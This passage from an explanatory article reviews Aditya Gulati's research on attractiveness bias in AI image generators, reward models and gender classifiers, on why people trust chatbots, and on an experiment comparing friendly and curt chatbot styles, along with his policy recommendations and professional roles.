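That later paper, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), doubled the number of faces to 26,400 by adding images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The researchers again found that attractiveness went with good traits and unattractiveness with bad ones. They also report that the newer model was more restrictive in some ways. Its faces were more alike in age, and they describe "gendered exposure patterns" and "geographic reductionism". Technical progress had not removed the problem, at least within this family of models.

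Other researchers have looked at many more generators. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared faces from 27 of them with photographs. The generated faces were more attractive on the whole, according to both automated measures and human raters. On two of the automated measures, a generated face had on average a 23% chance of scoring higher than the median professional fashion model.

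This finding makes a guess in Gulati's 2024 workshop paper more plausible. Earlier research had found that people trust AI-generated faces more than real ones, and Gulati and colleagues suggested that this might be because the generated faces were more attractive. Confirming this would require testing trust and attractiveness together.

Another result from 2025 is compatible with the audit, although the two may seem to conflict. When Doh and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 no description, it generated faces that were closer to its "unattractive" faces than to its "attractive" ones. This compares the model's pictures only with each other, so the faces it generates without a description could still look better than the average photograph.

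The bias may come partly from reward models, programs that predict which pictures people will like. Developers often use them to compare image generators and train them further. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested seven such models on edited faces and found a preference for attractive ones, whatever the caption. ImageReward showed less of this preference, possibly because the instructions for the people who labelled its training data put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic taste.

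If this explanation is right, a developer can unintentionally make a generator's faces more attractive by training it to produce pictures that people prefer. The bias would then grow with each round of improvement unless the developer checked for it. Developers could try to reduce it by changing the instructions they give to the people who compare the pictures.

### Why gender classifiers failed on "unhappy" women

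Doh and colleagues also tested how one AI system interprets faces generated by another. They gave the 13,200 images from 2025 to three gender classifiers, programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt.

DeepFace did worst, correctly identifying only 11.7% of "unhappy" women and 19.5% of "unsociable" women. Its accuracy on women exceeded 90% only for those described as "attractive". Its accuracy on men was close to perfect for every trait, but this is weak evidence of skill because a program that labels uncertain cases as men will be right about nearly all men and wrong about many women.

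InsightFace correctly classified 94.6% of "attractive" women and 73.0% of "unattractive" ones. For men, it was more accurate on faces with negative traits. FairFace's accuracy stayed above 90% throughout, though it was also slightly higher for "happy" women (98.6%) than for "unhappy" ones (92.2%).

Doh and colleagues suspect that make-up is part of the reason. In earlier work, Doh had found that "unattractive" women in generated images tended to look older, have neutral or downturned expressions and, especially if they were Asian, wear no make-up. Other researchers had found that gender classifiers rely heavily on cosmetics around the eyes and lips to recognise women, so a woman without make-up may lack the main feature they use. The team has not yet tested how much make-up, age and expression each contribute.

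Stable Diffusion may also have caused some of the errors. The pictures don't show real people, so the only "true" gender is the word in the prompt. Negative emotion words can make generated faces look more male, so some of the "unhappy women" may have looked like men to human eyes too. But the generator can't be the whole explanation, because the classifiers' results differed widely on the same faces, and FairFace recognised most of them as women.

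In his thesis, Gulati explores retraining gender classifiers with the faces in AHEAD as a remedy. The dataset suits this because it shows real people who reported their own gender. FairFace's results also give some reason to think better training data helps, since its developers built their dataset to balance race, gender and age.

AHEAD is less suited to correcting the worst errors. All its faces have neutral expressions, so a classifier can't learn from it what unhappy women look like. Retraining a classifier also wouldn't change the faces the generator produces.

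## What does he work on now, and what does he say should change?

Gulati now studies why people trust chatbots. He argues that people often trust a chatbot because of how it talks, whether or not its answers are reliable, and that regulators have paid too little attention to the difference between trust and reliability. On attractiveness bias, his earlier subject, he and his co-authors want developers to check AI systems for lookism as well as for gender and race bias.

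Aditya Gulati is a postdoctoral researcher under Nuria Oliver at ELLIS Alicante. He describes the post on his website as part of ELLIOT, a project in the European Union's Horizon research programme. He lists trust and reliance first among the research skills on his CV.

The halo effect connects the new subject to the old one. Just as people see an attractive face as a sign of intelligence, they may see a chatbot's fluent, polite writing as a sign that its answers are correct.

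### Deserving trust and getting it

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) distinguish between a system that deserves trust and one that people trust. The paper is an argument and contains no new data. Gulati presented it in Barcelona in April 2026 at a workshop of CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction.

The argument starts with factory machines. Operators train on a machine, follow set procedures and know what it can't do, and they trust it more as they watch it perform. They may still defer to it too much, which psychologists call automation bias, but they rarely think it has intentions.

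Chatbots give advice in conversation, as a person would, and this triggers other biases. Users may assume a chatbot is right because it sounds knowledgeable (authority bias), or believe that it cares about them (anthropomorphism).

Gulati and Oliver give four reasons people trust chatbots. Fluent, coherent writing makes a chatbot seem intelligent. Signs of empathy make it feel like a social partner, an effect known since ELIZA, a simple conversation program from 1966. Quick, confident and consistent replies lead people to expect it to be reliable. People also trust a chatbot because it saves them effort, even if they don't know how it works.

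Usefulness fits the argument less well than the other three. Someone who has used a chatbot to repair spreadsheets for a year, and has seen the spreadsheets work, has evidence that it is good at that job. The danger is that they will then trust it on a question where they can't check the answer, such as whether two medicines are safe together.

The two also suggest that plain text encourages people to confide because there is no face to judge them. They add that companies may avoid giving chatbots faces for this reason, but they offer no evidence about companies' motives.

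### Could better rules make people trust chatbots less?

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Gulati and Oliver argue that a chatbot might lose its users' trust by meeting these requirements. For example, people might become more wary of a chatbot if it disclosed its error rate and explained how it used personal data.

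If people trust chatbots too much, a good rule ought to make them more careful, so this is not an argument against the requirements. Gulati and Oliver would keep them as a standard for design and add a separate framework to explain why people trust a system in practice.

Their prediction that trust would fall if chatbots improved still needs testing. The research they cite shows only that people over-trust chatbots that fall short of the requirements. Some users might find honesty about errors reassuring.

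### The chatbot as a salesperson

Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson who works for the company that runs it. Good salespeople listen, adapt to the customer and know their product, and a chatbot can imitate much of this without any moral responsibility for the result. Gulati and Oliver cite OpenAI's plans to bring advertising to ChatGPT as a sign that the conflict of interest is growing.

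The comparison is a useful warning, since most people know to discount a salesperson's advice. But the paper also states, without comparing different kinds of chatbot, that a chatbot's objectives are "rarely aligned" with its users' well-being. A hospital's chatbot that reminds patients to take their medicine serves a different purpose from one that earns money by keeping people talking. Even a company that sells subscriptions has some reason to provide good answers, because disappointed customers can leave.

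The paper's proposals are for several groups:

- Designers should make chatbots signal errors, state their limits, suggest alternatives and prompt users to reflect.
- Companies should disclose their commercial aims, keep as little personal data as possible and audit the effects of their chatbots.
- Regulators should hold companies responsible for harm even when users trusted the system willingly, with particular care in health, finance, law and education.
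- Researchers should measure the gap between how trustworthy chatbots seem and how well they meet ethical standards. They should also follow users over long periods to look for effects on critical thinking.

Prompting users to reflect improved decisions in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. But convenience is one of the four sources of trust, so a company that interrupts its users may lose them to a rival that doesn't. That is a reason to expect little from voluntary action, but the paper does not specify what a binding rule would require or how a regulator would check compliance.

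*Earned, Not Manufactured* (Gulati, August 2026) is a single-author paper on regulation, written for a summit on AI leadership in Atlanta. Gulati argues that policymakers define trust through standards such as transparency, accountability and human oversight, while people can come to trust a chatbot whether or not it meets any of them. He considers the standards necessary, but wants regulators to base them on evidence about what leads people to trust a system to the right degree.

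In his paper with Oliver, Gulati mostly explained how undeserved trust arises. He now also asks what produces earned trust, which is harder to study because a researcher has to measure both how much people trust a system and how much they should.

### Does a friendly chatbot help people more?

Gulati is the third of five authors on *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), an experiment about a chatbot's manner, one possible influence on trust. The experimenters asked 470 adults in the United States to imagine arriving in a foreign capital without their phone or documents. Participants had to find their country's embassy on a map.

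Two groups got directions by chatting with NAVI, a guide that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One version was warm and encouraging, and the other was brief and curt. A control group of 158 people clicked through written directions instead. Participants had up to eight minutes, then chose one of 15 numbered buildings and were not told whether they were right.

| Result | Direct NAVI (157 people) | Friendly NAVI (155 people) |
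|---|---|---|
| Found the embassy | 62% | 76% |
| Satisfaction with the conversation (19 to 133) | 95.9 | 101.9 |
| NAVI helped solve the task (1 to 7) | 5.98 | 6.16 |
| The conversation felt natural (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.12 |

The differences in success and satisfaction were statistically significant, but the other two were not. The 14-percentage-point gap in success is large enough to matter, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 24 points. The effect on satisfaction was modest, since style explained only about 3% of the variation between people.

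Derner and colleagues told the two versions of the chatbot to offer different amounts of help, though they describe the versions as differing only in style. They told the friendly version to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused and to make sure the user understood, but told the direct version not to suggest any clarification. Some of the friendly version's advantage may therefore come from the extra help rather than from warmth.

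The control group did better than either chatbot group. The researchers suggest that asking questions and reading replies took effort that a simple map task did not justify. Another likely reason is that the control group received more information. Their written directions included details that distinguished similar landmarks, such as the four towers on the correct castle. NAVI gave those details only to people who asked. The result is a fair reason not to add a chatbot where a list would do, but it is little evidence about chatbots that provide the necessary details without being asked. The researchers also warn against applying it to navigation in general.

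The finding most relevant to Gulati's work on trust is that satisfaction was a poor guide to success. After the researchers allowed for style, gender and experience with chatbots, people who found the embassy rated the conversation only 2.3 points higher than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to find the embassy. This fits the idea that people can like a chatbot's help without knowing whether it worked. But the researchers did not measure trust, so the experiment can't show that friendliness made people trust NAVI more.

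The revised paper treats the difference between men's and women's results as exploratory. An early version reported that the friendly style improved success only among women, whose odds of success were nearly three times higher with friendly NAVI than with direct NAVI. The smaller difference among men was not significant, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two effects. The revised paper therefore advises designers to let users choose a style instead of assigning one by gender.

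The team also checked whether people copied NAVI's way of writing. Participants' messages did not become longer or warmer with the friendly version. Narrower features of their writing, such as the use of numbers and pronouns, had weak to moderate links with NAVI's, which may be partly because both sides were discussing the same route.

All the participants were native English speakers, and the researchers excluded people who reported neurodivergence, dyslexia or impaired vision. Each participant had one short conversation about an imaginary emergency. Derner and colleagues plan to repeat the study in a different culture and to look at longer use.

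### What he wants to change about appearance bias

In his thesis, Gulati asks computer vision researchers to treat lookism as a bias they must detect, measure and reduce. He recommends diverse training data, algorithms designed with lookism in mind, and continuous auditing. The chapter with these recommendations builds on the 2024 workshop paper he wrote with Lepri and Oliver.

The chapter outlines an audit of image generators. Auditors would check which ethnic groups, ages and body types appear, whether the pictures repeat stereotypes about jobs and social roles, and how wide a range of looks the system produces. They would also test how the system depicts cultural dress and settings, how realistic its pictures are, and how it responds to vague and detailed prompts. His later studies with Doh cover part of this list, mainly the links between looks, personal traits, gender and race.

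Gulati also points out that legal protection against discrimination by appearance varies widely between jurisdictions, and that lawmakers recognise such discrimination less often than discrimination by race, gender, age or disability. A company that audits only for legally protected characteristics could therefore miss lookism altogether. He notes growing recognition that better laws are needed, but does not draft any.

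In a 2024 article for the Royal Society, Gulati and Oliver called for transparency and ethical guidelines for beauty filters. They did not say whether an app should label every filtered picture or only those used for something important, such as a job application.

The main obstacle to all this is that attractiveness is subjective and depends partly on culture. An auditor can often find a person's age in a record, but not their attractiveness. Gulati cites studies in which raters largely agreed about attractiveness, or at least about unattractiveness, so measurement is possible. But someone has to choose the raters, and their standard of beauty then becomes part of the test. AHEAD has this limitation because its raters were mostly white and Western.

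Reducing one bias may also make another worse. In people, filters weakened the halo effect for intelligence but may have widened the gap between men and women. In most of the multimodal models, filters weakened race bias but strengthened gender bias. Neither experiment tested a model that someone had tried to correct, so this side effect is a concern but remains unproven. The results support Gulati's advice to examine appearance together with gender, age and race.

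The AI risks Gulati writes about are discrimination, manipulation, over-reliance, loss of privacy, and harm to users' self-image and critical thinking. His work on these does not show what he thinks of other risks.

### Public and professional roles

Gulati writes in his CV that he was invited to brief a "jury committee" of the European Parliament that was deliberating on the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. He probably means JURI, the Parliament's legal affairs committee. According to ELLIS Alicante's *Activities*, the institute's team presented its work to JURI members in Alicante on 22 February 2023. This partly supports his account, but the entry doesn't mention Gulati or the AI Act.

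He has helped organise two workshops on collaborative AI and human modelling at AAAI, a major AI conference. By his count, they drew more than 400 registrations. He has also co-organised a monthly ELLIS reading group on human-centred machine learning since 2021. In May 2026 he led its discussion of a paper on how language models contaminate online behavioural research. This problem is relevant to his own work because the beauty-filter and NAVI experiments both used participants recruited online.

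He was accessibility co-chair of CHI 2026, responsible for making the conference accessible to all of its more than 5,000 attendees. Oliver was one of the general chairs. In August Gulati returned to IIIT Bangalore, where he had studied, to give a guest lecture in a course on image generation.
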